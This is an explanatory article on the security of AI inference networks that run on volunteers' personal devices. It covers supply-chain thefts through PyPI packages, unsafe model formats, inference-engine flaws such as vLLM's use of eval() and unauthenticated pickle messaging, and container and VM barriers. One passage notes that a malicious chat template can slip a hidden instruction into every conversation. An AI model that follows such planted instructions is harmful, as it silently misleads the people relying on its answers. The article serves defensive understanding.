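# Running AI models on volunteers' personal devices: security and the risk of sandbox escape

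## What are volunteer-run AI networks, and who trusts whom?

A volunteer-run AI network runs AI models on ordinary people's computers, which their owners donate or rent out when they would otherwise sit idle. The work is nearly always inference, which means running a trained model to produce an output such as the answer to a question. Training produces the model's weights, billions of numbers stored in large files that many developers publish for anyone to download. An inference engine is the program that loads the weights, takes in a prompt and produces the output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It does most of its arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), a part that gamers and designers already own.

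A volunteer-run AI network involves three parties. The volunteer lets the network use a personal computer or phone, with or without pay. The requester is the person or company whose work runs on that device. The coordinator is the service that sends out each job, from a single prompt to a whole program, and collects the results. The volunteer and requester normally know nothing about each other. Even so, the volunteer accepts strangers' software and data on a machine that may also hold tax returns and family photographs, and the requester sends work to a device in a stranger's home.

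### From donated to paid computing

Volunteer computing is older than language models. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search began sending calculations to home computers in January 1996. SETI@home, which searched radio-telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, followed in 1999 and drew several hundred thousand volunteers. Each early project wrote a single program that both did the science and communicated with the project's servers. BOINC, which a group at the University of California, Berkeley started in 2002, moved the communication into a general client that ran on the volunteer's computer and fetched work for the projects the volunteer had joined. The client contacted the servers at intervals to ask for jobs because many home firewalls block incoming connections. In April 2020 Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 exaflops (2.43 billion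 billion calculations a second) using donated computer time.

Volunteers in those projects had to trust a known research group, which chose the programs. In a paid AI network, customers supply the work, and volunteers can gain by doing it badly. Lin and Zhang (2026) design a paid network around this incentive in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, and a service named BeeNet is an early live version of it. They argue that nobody has a motive to cheat in unpaid computing, but that a paid volunteer can save electricity by running a small model and passing it off as the large one the requester ordered.

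Some volunteers in older volunteer computing projects sent in false results or claimed credit for work they had not done, even though the credit was only points. Projects commonly dealt with this by running each job on two computers and comparing the results. Comparison is harder with language models because two honest runs on different hardware may give different answers. Checking an answer also takes about as much computation as producing it.

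### The path of one prompt

Requests on Darkbloom, a network that the company Eigen Labs runs on other people's Macs, take the usual route. According to Darkbloom's own description, the requester's program sends the prompt over an encrypted web connection to the coordinator, which picks a Mac, encrypts the prompt with that Mac's key, and forwards it. A background program on the Mac decrypts the prompt and passes it to the inference engine, which runs the model on the GPU, and the answer goes back to the requester. Before the coordinator sends any work, the Mac must provide attestation, which is signed evidence, rooted in the hardware, of what software it is running. Darkbloom has also hardened the background program against inspection by the Mac's owner. But *Project Darkbloom*, Eigen Labs' launch announcement of April 2026, lists the coordinator among the parts that users still have to trust.

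BeeNet's design adds a paper trail that relies on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short string that a fixed formula computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, so each hash identifies one exact version. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. It shows who approved a file or message, but not whether the contents are harmless.

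In Lin and Zhang's scheme, the volunteer's machine first signs a quote listing its hardware, the models it can run, its hours and its price, and the coordinator tests the claim with questions whose answers it already has. The requester names a model, a deadline and a maximum price, and says whether outside machines may read the prompt. The coordinator then signs a job envelope containing the hash of the model's weights and the agreed price. Volunteer and requester each keep a copy, so the coordinator cannot change the terms later without being noticed. The device returns its output with a signed proof of completion, and device and coordinator both sign a receipt. Payment follows a confirmation period, seven days in the paper's worked example, during which an auditor may run the job again.

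The volunteer's device opens an outbound connection to a relay, much as BOINC clients connected to their servers, so the home router needs no open port. This keeps strangers on the internet from contacting the machine directly, but it doesn't screen the jobs, which arrive over that same connection.

### What each party can do to the others

Every step on that route leaves one party dependent on another. The table lists the main possibilities in a network without special protections.

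| Who acts | Against the volunteer | Against the requester | Against the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | In a shared job, spoil the work of other volunteers' devices | Read the prompt, alter the answer, run a cheaper model, drop the job | Claim pay for work not done, misstate the hardware |
| Requester | Send input or programs that attack the device, or use it for unlawful work | Overload devices that other requesters need | Dispute honest results, attack the service |
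| Coordinator | Install harmful updates, send harmful jobs, withhold pay | Read or keep prompts, choose an unsafe device, overcharge | – |

The coordinator has the most power. It usually supplies both the jobs and the software, which the volunteer installs with whatever permissions the installer requests. For example, the Mac program described in Darkbloom's *Cost-efficient private AI inference* runs in the background and updates itself, so a volunteer who has checked the current version and is satisfied with it must also trust whoever can publish the next one.

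Volunteers can be cheated without anyone breaking into their devices, because a busy graphics card looks the same to its owner whether its work is useful or not. According to a preprint cited in Europa Press' *El 'Airbnb' de la inferencia* (2026), Pearl, a network that promised to turn cryptocurrency mining into AI work, had the equivalent of 320,000 graphics cards doing useless calculations.

Some networks have no central coordinator. In Mesh LLM, which pools the GPUs of whoever joins, devices announce themselves and their models to one another (McKelvey, 2026). A group can run a private mesh or join the public one. The powers a coordinator would hold still exist, but they are spread out. Someone writes the program that every member installs, the project runs two relays for devices that cannot connect directly, and the software's admission rules determine which strangers can join.

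### One device or a chain of devices

The simplest way to divide work is to put a whole model on each device and send each prompt to one device. Each device can then run only models that fit in its memory. Darkbloom's *The compute grid powered by people* lists a model with 22 GB of weights as the best earner for a laptop with 128 GB of memory, but the largest open models are too big for almost all personal machines.

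A network can split a large model across volunteers' devices. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer turns a list of numbers, called activations, from the layer below into a new list for the layer above. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues built a system called Petals and ran it with the help of volunteers, as they describe in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023). Petals stores a block of consecutive layers on each volunteer's device. The requester's computer keeps only the parts that translate between text and numbers, which are under 3% of the weights for the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM. The requester's computer finds the fastest chain of devices that covers every layer, sends in the activations for one token, receives the result from the end of the chain, picks the next token and starts again.

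This is still faster than running the model on a single home machine. A model of BLOOM's size needs about 350 GB of memory, so one GPU can run it only by copying the layers in from ordinary memory for every token. At 31.5 GB a second, the speed that Borzunov and colleagues assume, the copying alone takes 11 seconds per token. The activations for one token are only about 24 kilobytes, which a household connection can easily carry. In their tests, Petals generated text at least ten times faster than the copying method.

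Generating text through a chain of devices is sensitive to network delay, because a text of *t* tokens passing through *n* devices takes on the order of *n* × *t* transfers, one after another. For example, a chain of four devices has five links, including the links to and from the requester's computer. At 20 milliseconds a link, each token spends 100 milliseconds in transit, so the text cannot appear faster than ten tokens a second. Home machines also disconnect without warning. In Petals, the requester's computer keeps a record of what it sent to each stage, so that a replacement device can rebuild the lost state.

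Mesh LLM combines the methods. According to McKelvey, it runs a model on the user's own machine if it can, passes the request to another member who has the model loaded, or splits the model so that layers 0 to 15 sit on one device and 16 to 31 on the next. In *FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised*, Belshaw and Watson (2026) first planned to use co/core, a co-operative in which members' computers do whole jobs for one another, but switched to SwarmLLM, which runs one model across all the computers in the room.

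When a model is split across a chain of devices, the requester has to trust every volunteer in the chain, rather than the single volunteer who would otherwise run the whole model. Any one device can ruin the answer by passing on wrong numbers. Each volunteer's engine also takes in data from other volunteers' machines as well as from the requester. Petals can compare hashes to confirm that the requester and the next device received the same activations, but a device that sends the same wrong numbers to both would pass that test.

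Unlike all of these networks, CrowdGPT uses volunteers' machines to train a model, which changes its weights, whereas inference only uses them. In 2023, Borzunov and colleagues cited several projects that had already trained language models on pooled idle GPUs, so Europa Press overstates the problem when it reports that delays between distant machines make training on such networks unworkable. Training does need far more traffic between machines than inference, and most of the commercial networks don't do it.

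### The networks in 2026

Salad, a company in Utah, is the largest current network by published count, with more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*. Salad began by paying gamers to let an app run in the background, and turned to AI inference when a change in the cryptocurrency Ethereum ended the income from mining. Trend Hunter's *Salad.com Turned 400 Million Idle Gaming PCs Into an AI Cloud* (2026) gives its price as roughly $0.99 per GPU-hour, compared with $3 to $7 on the major cloud platforms. The 400 million in that title must be a count of machines that might join, since it is more than six thousand times the number of GPUs active on a given day.

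In September 2026, several news outlets covered Far Labs, in Abu Dhabi, and Evolving Edge, in Austin, Texas, as a kind of Airbnb for inference. The coverage amounts to one piece of reporting, an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* titled *Cash in on the AI Boom by Renting Out Your Spare Compute*. Tom's Hardware based its report on that article, Europa Press drew on both, and the news site AInauten cites only the *Spectrum* article. The performance figures in the article come from the companies themselves.

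Claims about these networks deserve some caution. Far Labs claims a delay of 100 milliseconds or less, although its software splits models across several machines, where delays add up. HotHardware's *Get Paid To Run AI* reported that Far Labs would open fully to developers from the second quarter of 2026, but in mid-September the launch was still some weeks away. Europa Press estimates pay at $4.41 a month, while Tom's Hardware describes it as something close to minimum wage. An American on the minimum wage earns more than $4.41 in an hour, so at least one of the two is badly wrong. Evolving Edge is further along and has an open test version. Its chief executive, John Federico, says the network could lose 100 of 250,000 machines and keep running. That should reassure requesters, but it has no bearing on the safety of any one volunteer's computer.

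A commenter on Hacker News saw 78 machines online around the time of Darkbloom's launch. Eigen Labs first offered Mac owners 95% of the revenue and then, during the public test phase, all of it. Darkbloom's website projects $204.89 a month, or nearly $7 a day, for one well-equipped laptop producing output 60% of the time. Tom's Hardware reported in *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference* that earnings had dropped to $1.23 a day by the end of October 2026. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but a researcher at Eigen Labs said earnings fell because data centres have become so much cheaper to run that they can cut prices steeply and still profit.

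Volunteers' margins on BeeNet are just as thin. Lin and Zhang calculate that a volunteer earns $0.056 per million tokens at BeeNet's published prices. A 350-watt graphics card that serves one request at a time, at 100 tokens a second, uses $0.078 of electricity to produce them, even at a cheap $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. The volunteer makes money only if the coordinator can supply enough jobs to run many at once. If that raises output to 400 tokens a second, the electricity cost falls to $0.019 per million tokens.

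These payments affect security because they reward owners for leaving their machines on. Darkbloom pays a base reward only to Macs that stay online for at least 90% of each payment period, so the typical paid device earns perhaps a dollar for running strangers' work at night while nobody is watching it.

### The barriers and their names

A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can see and do. The host is the volunteer's own operating system and files, outside any sandbox. The two kinds of sandbox that matter most here differ in how they use the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files and devices.

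A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the system. It has its own folders and may be unable to see programs outside it, but it shares a kernel with the system it runs on. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor creates the VM and keeps it separate from the host. A sandbox escape happens when code inside a container, VM or other sandbox gains access to the host that the sandbox was meant to prevent.

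A software-defined network is also a barrier, because its software settings determine which machines can connect and under what limits, regardless of what the physical cables and radios would allow. Examples include the virtual network inside a VM and the encrypted connections among Mesh LLM's members, where a device's address is its public key. Network crossing means that a job reaches machines or services that its network rules were meant to block, such as the volunteer's router or a nearby file server. If the rules have a gap, a job can do this from inside an intact container. Code can also escape to the host without reaching any other machine.

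### What the volunteer agrees to accept

For volunteers, the networks differ most in what they accept from outside. The most restrictive design is a fixed program that accepts only prompts. BeeNet comes close, since volunteers declare in advance which models their machines can run, and the coordinator looks for a machine that already has the right one loaded. Petals is similar but accepts activations instead of text. In such designs, a stranger controls only the input. The program treats that input as data, so an attacker who wants the volunteer's files must first find a flaw that lets the input take control of the program.

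Downloading new model files increases the volunteer's risk. A Darkbloom volunteer picks from a catalogue that the coordinator supplies, and the program downloads the weights onto the Mac, according to Darkbloom. Mesh LLM offers a catalogue of more than 40 models. A model file runs to many gigabytes and has an internal structure that the engine must interpret, so it gives an attacker more places to hide something than a prompt does. Some file formats can also carry code that runs when the file is loaded. The risk depends largely on who picks the files. A short list from the coordinator exposes the volunteer to the coordinator's mistakes, but if a network let requesters supply their own models, a stranger would control the entire file.

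The broadest arrangement lets customers run whole programs on volunteers' machines. Salad's cloud service runs containers that its customers build. Darkbloom has an add-on, Darkbloom Sandbox, that runs CI jobs (the automatic building and testing of customers' software) in VMs on volunteers' Macs. It requires a desktop session that stays logged in. According to Darkbloom's setup guide, volunteers choose separately whether to host these jobs. A volunteer who serves only prompts agrees to much less than one who also hosts CI jobs.

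The risk rises in this order because the attacker has less to do each time. An attacker who can only send prompts needs one flaw to get any code running on the device and, if the engine runs in a sandbox, a second flaw to escape it. A malicious model file may remove the need for the first flaw. A container or CI job always removes it, because the device runs the stranger's code by design, and only the sandbox separates that code from the host.

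The ranking holds only between networks with equally good barriers. A stranger's program in a well-maintained VM may threaten the host less than a prompt sent to an engine that runs with the volunteer's full permissions. A company's description also doesn't always show where its network ranks. Far Labs and Evolving Edge both promise sandboxed inference on small open models, which suggests that volunteers' devices receive prompts and model files. But Evolving Edge distributes work with Ray, an open-source framework that data centres use to run all kinds of programs across many machines. The company's own settings then limit the work to inference, and an update can change those settings.

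## What arrives on the volunteer's machine?

A volunteer's machine keeps receiving software and data for as long as it belongs to a network. The client program arrives first, followed by its updates, the third-party packages it depends on, model files, prompts and, in some networks, messages from other volunteers' devices. The client, updates and packages are programs, so a harmful one can do damage without exploiting another flaw. Model files, prompts and messages should be plain data, but they can cause unwanted code to run if the software that reads them treats part of the data as instructions or has a bug that lets an attacker take control.

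### The client program

The client program normally comes from the coordinator, but an attacker can offer volunteers a fake or altered copy. BOINC's developers therefore sign their official builds with a key belonging to the University of California, Berkeley, and BOINC's *Security* advises volunteers to install an official build or compile the program themselves.

BOINC volunteers also choose which projects' programs to run, and anyone can start a project. IBM warns volunteers about malware disguised as research and about sites that imitate known projects, though it describes both as uncommon. People who join a paid AI network usually make only one decision, because the coordinator supplies both the client and the jobs.

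Eigen Labs treats the hashes of Darkbloom's program files as part of the network's security. Checking them can expose an altered copy, but not a flaw or a hidden function in the official release.

### Updates, and how BOINC signs them

The coordinator normally controls automatic updates, but anyone who steals its publishing credentials can also send them. Thieves used stolen credentials this way against Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet unrelated to volunteer computing. According to The Hacker News (2025), a wave of attacks on software developers in November 2025 probably exposed the company's secrets on the code-hosting site GitHub, including a key for publishing to the Chrome Web Store. With that key, the thieves bypassed the company's internal review, uploaded their own build of the wallet's browser extension and stole about $8.5 million.

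BOINC limits this danger by separating the power to approve a program from the server that distributes it. According to BOINC's *Code signing*, each project creates a private and a public RSA key, and its server sends the public key to a volunteer's client when the client attaches to the project. For each new version of its application, the project uses the private key to sign every file. The client downloads the files and their signatures, then uses the public key to check that each signature matches its file.

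In simplified form, the project turns a file's hash *h* into a signature *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*, where *d* is the secret part of the key. The client has only *n* and a public number *e*. It computes *s*^*e* mod *n*, which should give *h* again, and compares the result with the hash of the file it received. Someone who breaks into the server can replace the file, but that changes *h*. Nobody can compute the matching *s* without *d*, so volunteers' clients will reject the replacement.

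The security of BOINC's code signing depends on where a project keeps its private key. An intruder who finds an unencrypted key on the server can sign false code files that clients will accept, although BOINC's documentation says without qualification that attackers who break into a server cannot do this. BOINC's developers suggest encrypting the key and decrypting it only to add a new version, but an intruder who records keystrokes could capture the passphrase. The strictest option is to sign files on a computer that never connects to a network and carry them back and forth on a USB stick.

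A project can also change its key without disturbing its volunteers by signing the new public key with the old private key, so that existing clients accept the new key. The example command in BOINC's instructions creates a 1024-bit key, a length that the US standards institute NIST has disallowed for new signatures since 2014.

An AI network that used this scheme would have the same weaknesses. Because the server sends volunteers the public key, anyone who joins while an intruder controls the server may receive the intruder's key. And if malware has already reached the source code or a third-party library, the project will sign it too. BOINC's *Server security* therefore tells projects to examine every change to their code and to make sure that third-party libraries are safe.

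### Packages from public repositories

An AI program may depend on dozens of third-party Python packages, so checking them is a large task. Installers usually fetch them from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository. A package's maintainers, and anyone who steals their credentials, control what it contains. Its code normally runs with all the permissions of the program that loads it.

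In 2024, thieves used PyPI to rob participants in Bittensor, a network that pays people in a cryptocurrency, TAO, for contributing computing power and AI models. Participants managed the keys to their money with a Python package named bittensor. On May 22, someone with leaked PyPI credentials uploaded a fake version 6.12.2 before the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor, could release the real one. According to Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), the attacker changed only one file, which handled wallets. Whenever a user's program retrieved a decrypted key, the altered code also sent a copy to a web address that closely resembled the foundation's.

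The foundation ran its release script that evening. It appears to have produced an error, presumably because PyPI already had a version 6.12.2. Manifold suggests that a long network upgrade under way at the same time may have hidden the error, and notes that no automated checks ran before the release.

The thieves then waited almost six weeks. On July 2 they took about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million, according to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024). The foundation noticed the unusual transfers after 20 minutes and halted transactions 15 minutes later. Manifold helped close a bridge that moved TAO to the Ethereum network, which stopped another 10,000 TAO from getting through. The likely victims had installed the package between May 22 and May 29 and then used it for certain transactions, such as transfers.

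This was a confirmed theft from people in a network that pays for computing power. The package ran as ordinary software with access to the keys, which was all the thieves needed. The theft involved no sandbox escape or malicious job. The foundation removed the package from PyPI, reviewed its code, and promised better verification, more frequent audits and closer monitoring.

Attacks on Bittensor users continued on August 6, 2025, when someone published five packages to PyPI within 25 minutes, according to Cyber Security News' *Threat Actors Using Typosquatted PyPI Packages to Steal Cryptocurrency from Bittensor Wallets*. The packages had names such as "bitensor" and relied on users mistyping or misreading the official names. But in March 2026, attackers again got a harmful version of an official package, bittensor-wallet 4.0.2, onto PyPI.

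*bittensor-wallet 4.0.2 Compromised on PyPI* (Likhith, 2026) compares that version with the previous one and identifies added code that stole keys as users unlocked them. The attackers compiled this code into the package's main library, where nobody could simply read it. It did nothing on a computer that had been running for less than 20 minutes, because security researchers often test packages on freshly started machines. The attackers also removed the step that attaches a signed record of where the package was built. They did not change the public source code on GitHub, so comparing it with PyPI's copy would have exposed the added code, but few users make that comparison. Likhith says the compromised version was available for about 48 hours, although the upload and withdrawal times in the same account are 55 hours apart.

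Compromising a popular general-purpose package gives attackers access to many more machines. LiteLLM, which lets programs use many different language models, has 15 to 20 million installs a week. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how attackers obtained a publishing token through Trivy, a compromised security scanner, and released versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and other credentials when installed. Users and automated systems downloaded these versions more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. LiteLLM would normally have had about 258,000 installs in that time, so PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installs fetch whatever version is newest. Stolen credentials can let the attackers into more packages, where they can repeat the process.

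A network can avoid much of this exposure by specifying its packages in advance in a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of each one. The installer then refuses anything that does not match. PyPI also recommends a cooldown, which makes the installer ignore versions less than, say, three days old. That would have kept out the LiteLLM malware and the 2026 Bittensor wallet, since both came off PyPI within three days. It would not have protected someone who installed the 2024 Bittensor package on its fifth day. A cooldown can also delay urgent fixes unless security updates are exempt.

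Volunteers rarely make these choices, because the network's developers decide which packages the client installs and when. Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a statement by PyPI's Seth Larson quoted in Willison (2026). The rule keeps attackers from tampering with old, trusted releases, but it would not have stopped any of the Bittensor attacks, which all used new version numbers or new names.

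### Model files

A model's developer produces the original weights, but other people often compress them or convert them to another format before a coordinator adds them to its catalogue. Any of these people can change the file. What a changed file can do to the volunteer's machine depends largely on its format.

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving data, and PyTorch, the most common toolkit for building AI models, has long used it to save weights. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, such as "create a list" or "add this number". Some objects need code to rebuild them, so a file can also include an instruction to call a named function with given inputs. Ordinary pickle loading doesn't restrict which functions a file can name, so an attacker can name one that runs commands on the computer. Those commands run while the file is loading, before the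 model produces any output.

PyTorch 2.6, released in January 2025, made its loader accept only the few functions needed to rebuild weights by default. The release also fixed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let malicious files bypass this restriction when users turned it on in older versions.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, designed the safetensors format to remove the problem. Tensors are the grids of numbers that make up a model's weights. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header is plain text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions. The rest of the file contains the numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the loader only has to copy numbers into memory.

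The loader can also check that the start and end positions in the header match each tensor's size. A tensor with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns of two-byte numbers must occupy 4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes. If its start and end positions are any other distance apart, the loader can reject the file.

Safetensors protects only the loading of the weights. Some models come with separate Python files that define how their layers work, and a program set to allow those files will run a stranger's code. The format also cannot show who made the weights or whether someone has tampered with them; model signing is meant to show both.

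Many people who run models on personal computers use GGUF, the file format of the inference engine llama.cpp. A GGUF file contains the model's weights and the settings the engine needs. Like safetensors, it holds data rather than instructions to call functions, but its structure is more complicated. The software that reads it is written in C and C++, which do not automatically stop a program from writing outside the memory set aside for it. In 2024, researchers at the software company Databricks reported several flaws of this kind in the GGUF reader. In one of them, the reader calculated how much memory to reserve for the settings by multiplying the number of settings listed in the file by the size of one entry. If that number was large enough, the result exceeded what the computer could represent and wrapped around to a small one, so the reader reserved too little memory and wrote past the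 end of it. The developers fixed the flaws by adding checks.

GGUF files also usually contain a chat template. A language model takes in one continuous text, so the engine uses the template to combine the messages in a conversation and mark who wrote each one. Templates are written in Jinja, a small programming language that can reach parts of Python when it runs inside Python. In 2024, security researchers found that llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, processed these templates without Jinja's sandbox, which blocks access to dangerous parts of Python. A malicious template could therefore run code on the computer that loaded the model. The fix for this flaw, CVE-2024-34359, was to run templates in the sandbox.

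A chat template can do harm even if it never runs code on the host. It can add a hidden instruction to every conversation, which changes the model's answers but not its weights. The volunteer would see nothing unusual, and the requester would receive the altered answers.

### Prompts and the model's own output

The requester controls the prompt and, to a large extent, the model's answer, since they can often get a particular piece of text just by asking for it. An inference engine should therefore treat the prompt and the answer as untrusted input, meaning it should handle them safely even if an attacker chose every character.

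vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, failed to do this in a flaw known as CVE-2025-9141. The flaw involved tool calls, which let a model use other software. An application gives the model a list of available functions, such as one that looks up the weather, along with the inputs each one takes. To use a function, the model writes its name and inputs in a set format. A part of the engine called a parser then converts this text into values that a program can use, for example by turning the characters "12" into the number 12.

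vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did not know how to convert inputs of unfamiliar types. It passed them to `eval()`, a Python function that treats text as Python code and runs it. This works well for harmless text such as a list of numbers, but `eval()` will also run harmful code. The advisory that vLLM (2025) published in August warned that any authenticated user could run code on the server by getting the model to include it in a tool call.

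According to the copy of the advisory held by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, the flaw could be exploited only if the server's operator had enabled tool calls and selected the Qwen3-Coder parser, and the input's type was missing or unrecognised. The flaw appeared in version 0.10.0 and was fixed in version 0.10.1.1. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10. The entry dates from July 2026, almost a year after the fix.

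Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw as important but not critical because an attacker would need valid login credentials. That rating makes sense for a company's internal server, which only employees can use. A volunteer network sells access to the public, so needing an account would hardly slow an attacker. Requesters also normally supply the list of functions, including their input types. Still, the advisory describes no actual attack, and the flaw would have endangered a volunteer only if the network used an affected version with those settings.

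Prompts can also contain more than text. vLLM accepts prompt embeddings, lists of numbers that take the place of words. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) describes a flaw in how vLLM versions 0.10.2 and later loaded them. The flaw came from a change in PyTorch, which vLLM used to load the numbers, rather than from malicious code in either package. PyTorch 2.8.0 had turned off, by default, some checks on sparse tensors, which save space by storing only the non-zero values and their positions. A requester could send a tensor with false positions and make the engine write outside the memory reserved for it. This could crash the engine and might allow the requester to run code.

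A coordinator that forwards only plain text, and rejects embeddings and tool calls, would prevent requesters from exploiting either flaw. But requesters would lose features that many applications need, especially tool calls.

### Messages from other devices

In a network that splits a model across several machines, a volunteer's engine also handles messages from other volunteers' devices. *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (Ryabinin and Gusev, 2020) describes a way for such devices to find one another without a coordinator. Each device stores a small part of a shared address book. In a network of *N* devices, each needs contact details for only about log *N* others and can look up any entry in a similar number of requests, on the order of 20 for a million devices. The network can keep working when some devices drop out, but its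 members must accept messages from unknown devices. Far Labs instead routes all communication through its own control system, so the company controls what reaches each device.

Several inference engines have handled messages between machines unsafely. The security software company Oligo Security disclosed a group of related flaws that it named ShadowMQ, which The Hacker News (2025) covered in November. According to Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, the engines used ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs, with a function that automatically unpickles whatever arrives. The connections had no authentication, so anyone who could reach one could send a message that ran code on the machine. A pickle model file can also run code, but the attacker has to persuade someone to download it.

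Oligo's researchers first found the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. They later found nearly identical code in other engines and traced it to developers copying from one another. The affected file in SGLang begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular's Max Server had borrowed from both. The table shows how each project had responded by the time Oligo disclosed its findings.

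| Software | Flaw | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a plain-text data format, in October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer, safe version of its engine the default in May 2025 |
| Nvidia TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on the sender in May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format, in June 2025 |
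| SGLang | No CVE number | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | No CVE number | Had not fixed the flaw |

Of these fixes, using JSON or msgpack would protect volunteers better than Nvidia's, because those formats carry only data, whoever the sender is. Nvidia's engine now checks each message for an HMAC, a code that only someone with a shared secret key can compute. That works in a data centre, where one company owns all the machines. If a volunteer network gave every member the key, a malicious member could still send a harmful message with a valid code.

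Oligo demonstrated attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server, and found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. It did not report an attack on a volunteer network. A home router would block most outsiders from reaching an engine with this flaw, but it offers less protection if peer-to-peer software delivers other members' messages directly to the engine.

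Ray, the framework that Evolving Edge uses to distribute jobs, is designed to run code from other machines. Ray's *Security* explains that Ray is designed for a safe network and trusted code, and that it will run any code it receives, including software meant to take over the computer. Ray also uses a form of pickle to send Python objects between machines. It can run several jobs on the same group of machines, called a cluster, but does not try to isolate them from one another. Its developers tell operators to use separate clusters for jobs that must stay apart, and to provide all security and isolation outside Ray. Ray 2.52.0 and later can require a secret token from anyone who connects, but the developers describe this as an extra layer of security that does not replace a controlled network.

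Ray's assumptions suit a data centre better than a collection of strangers' homes, but this does not mean that Evolving Edge's volunteers are exposed. An operator can add the isolation that Ray requires, and the company's promised sandbox may provide it. Tom's Hardware reports that the company also encrypts communication, but encryption protects messages in transit without making the code inside them safe. The volunteer's safety therefore depends on the sandbox and on who can submit work to the Ray cluster.

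## How do containers and virtual machines protect the volunteer?

Suppose a malicious job on a volunteer's computer tries to read a tax return in the volunteer's home folder. A program normally cannot read the disk directly, so the job has to open the file through a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Each kind of sandbox interferes with that call at a different point and therefore depends on different software being free of bugs.

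### One file, five arrangements

If the job runs as an ordinary program under the volunteer's own account, almost nothing stops it from opening the volunteer's files. The kernel allows this because the account has permission, so an attacker doesn't need to exploit a bug. macOS asks the user before a program first opens the Documents, Desktop or Downloads folder. But if the volunteer has already granted the client program wide access, the jobs it starts may inherit that access.

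If the job runs under a separate user account, the same kernel check stops it from opening the volunteer's tax return. This works only if the kernel's code is sound and the file permissions are right, and wrong permissions are easy to overlook. Until 2021, Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, let every account on a computer read new users' home folders by default. The job can still use the network and make most system calls, and a kernel bug may let it gain an administrator's powers.

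A container has its own folders, so inside it `/home/ana/tax.pdf` either does not exist or refers to one of the container's own files. The kernel also limits the container's memory and processor time, removes some administrator powers and blocks selected system calls. But the same kernel controls the volunteer's disk, and both the kernel and the container runtime, the program that sets up the container, must enforce every one of these limits correctly. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running AI agents, points out that a kernel bug that affects one container affects them all.

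In a VM, the system call goes to the guest kernel, which runs inside the VM. The guest kernel has only a virtual disk, usually one large file on the host, and the tax return is not on it. The processor checks the guest's memory accesses against a table that the hypervisor controls, so even an attacker who takes over the guest kernel cannot directly read the host's memory. To get out, the attacker needs a bug in the hypervisor or in the software that simulates the VM's disk, network card and other devices. That software runs on the host and has to process whatever the guest sends it.

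A microVM reduces the risk by simulating only a few devices. *Tracekit Box* uses a microVM called Firecracker partly for that reason and partly because it starts fast enough for every job to have its own VM.

Some networks could also run a model inside a browser tab. Web pages run JavaScript and WebAssembly, which have no function for opening a file by its path. A page can read a volunteer's tax return, for example, only if the volunteer selects the file. To get around this restriction, an attacker would first need a bug in the browser's engine. In Chrome and similar browsers, the engine runs in a process with very few permissions, so the attacker would normally need another bug, in the browser's main process or the kernel, to reach the file.

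### The hidden Linux VM on Windows and Mac computers

The containers that AI developers use depend on features of the Linux kernel, so Windows and Mac computers run them inside a Linux VM that most owners never notice. Docker Desktop, a common program for running containers on personal computers, sets up this VM during installation. On Windows, it normally uses Windows Subsystem for Linux 2 (WSL2), which runs a Linux kernel on Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor.

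A job in such a container must normally escape from the container into the Linux VM and then from the VM to the host. A shared folder can remove the second barrier because it is a host folder that the VM can open. Most jobs need one to receive input and return output, but by default WSL2 shares the whole Windows drive, which is available inside Linux as `/mnt/c`. Docker Desktop on a Mac shares the folder that contains users' home folders with its VM.

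A container can open these folders only if its own settings include them. But a job that escaped from a container into WSL2 could read the tax return through `/mnt/c` without exploiting a bug in Hyper-V. Windows would still apply the permissions of the account that started WSL2, which on a home computer is usually the volunteer's own.

BOINC's container jobs on Windows work this way. According to BOINC's *Docker app implementation*, a wrapper program opens a WSL command line as root, with full administrator's powers within Linux, to build and start the container. The Linux system shares the host's files, and the wrapper makes the job's own folder available in the container. The effective barrier protecting the tax return is therefore the container and the Linux kernel it shares. The VM still protects the Windows kernel and other programs' memory. An owner can turn off WSL's automatic file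 sharing, but BOINC's wrapper works from a folder on the Windows drive, so its jobs would probably fail unless the owner shared that folder separately.

Other convenience features also create security risks. *user Security*, a chapter of the manual for the VM program VirtualBox, warns that anyone who connects to a guest over the network can also reach its shared folders. VirtualBox turns off clipboard sharing for new VMs because the guest could otherwise read whatever the user had copied, such as a password.

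### Protected VMs on Android

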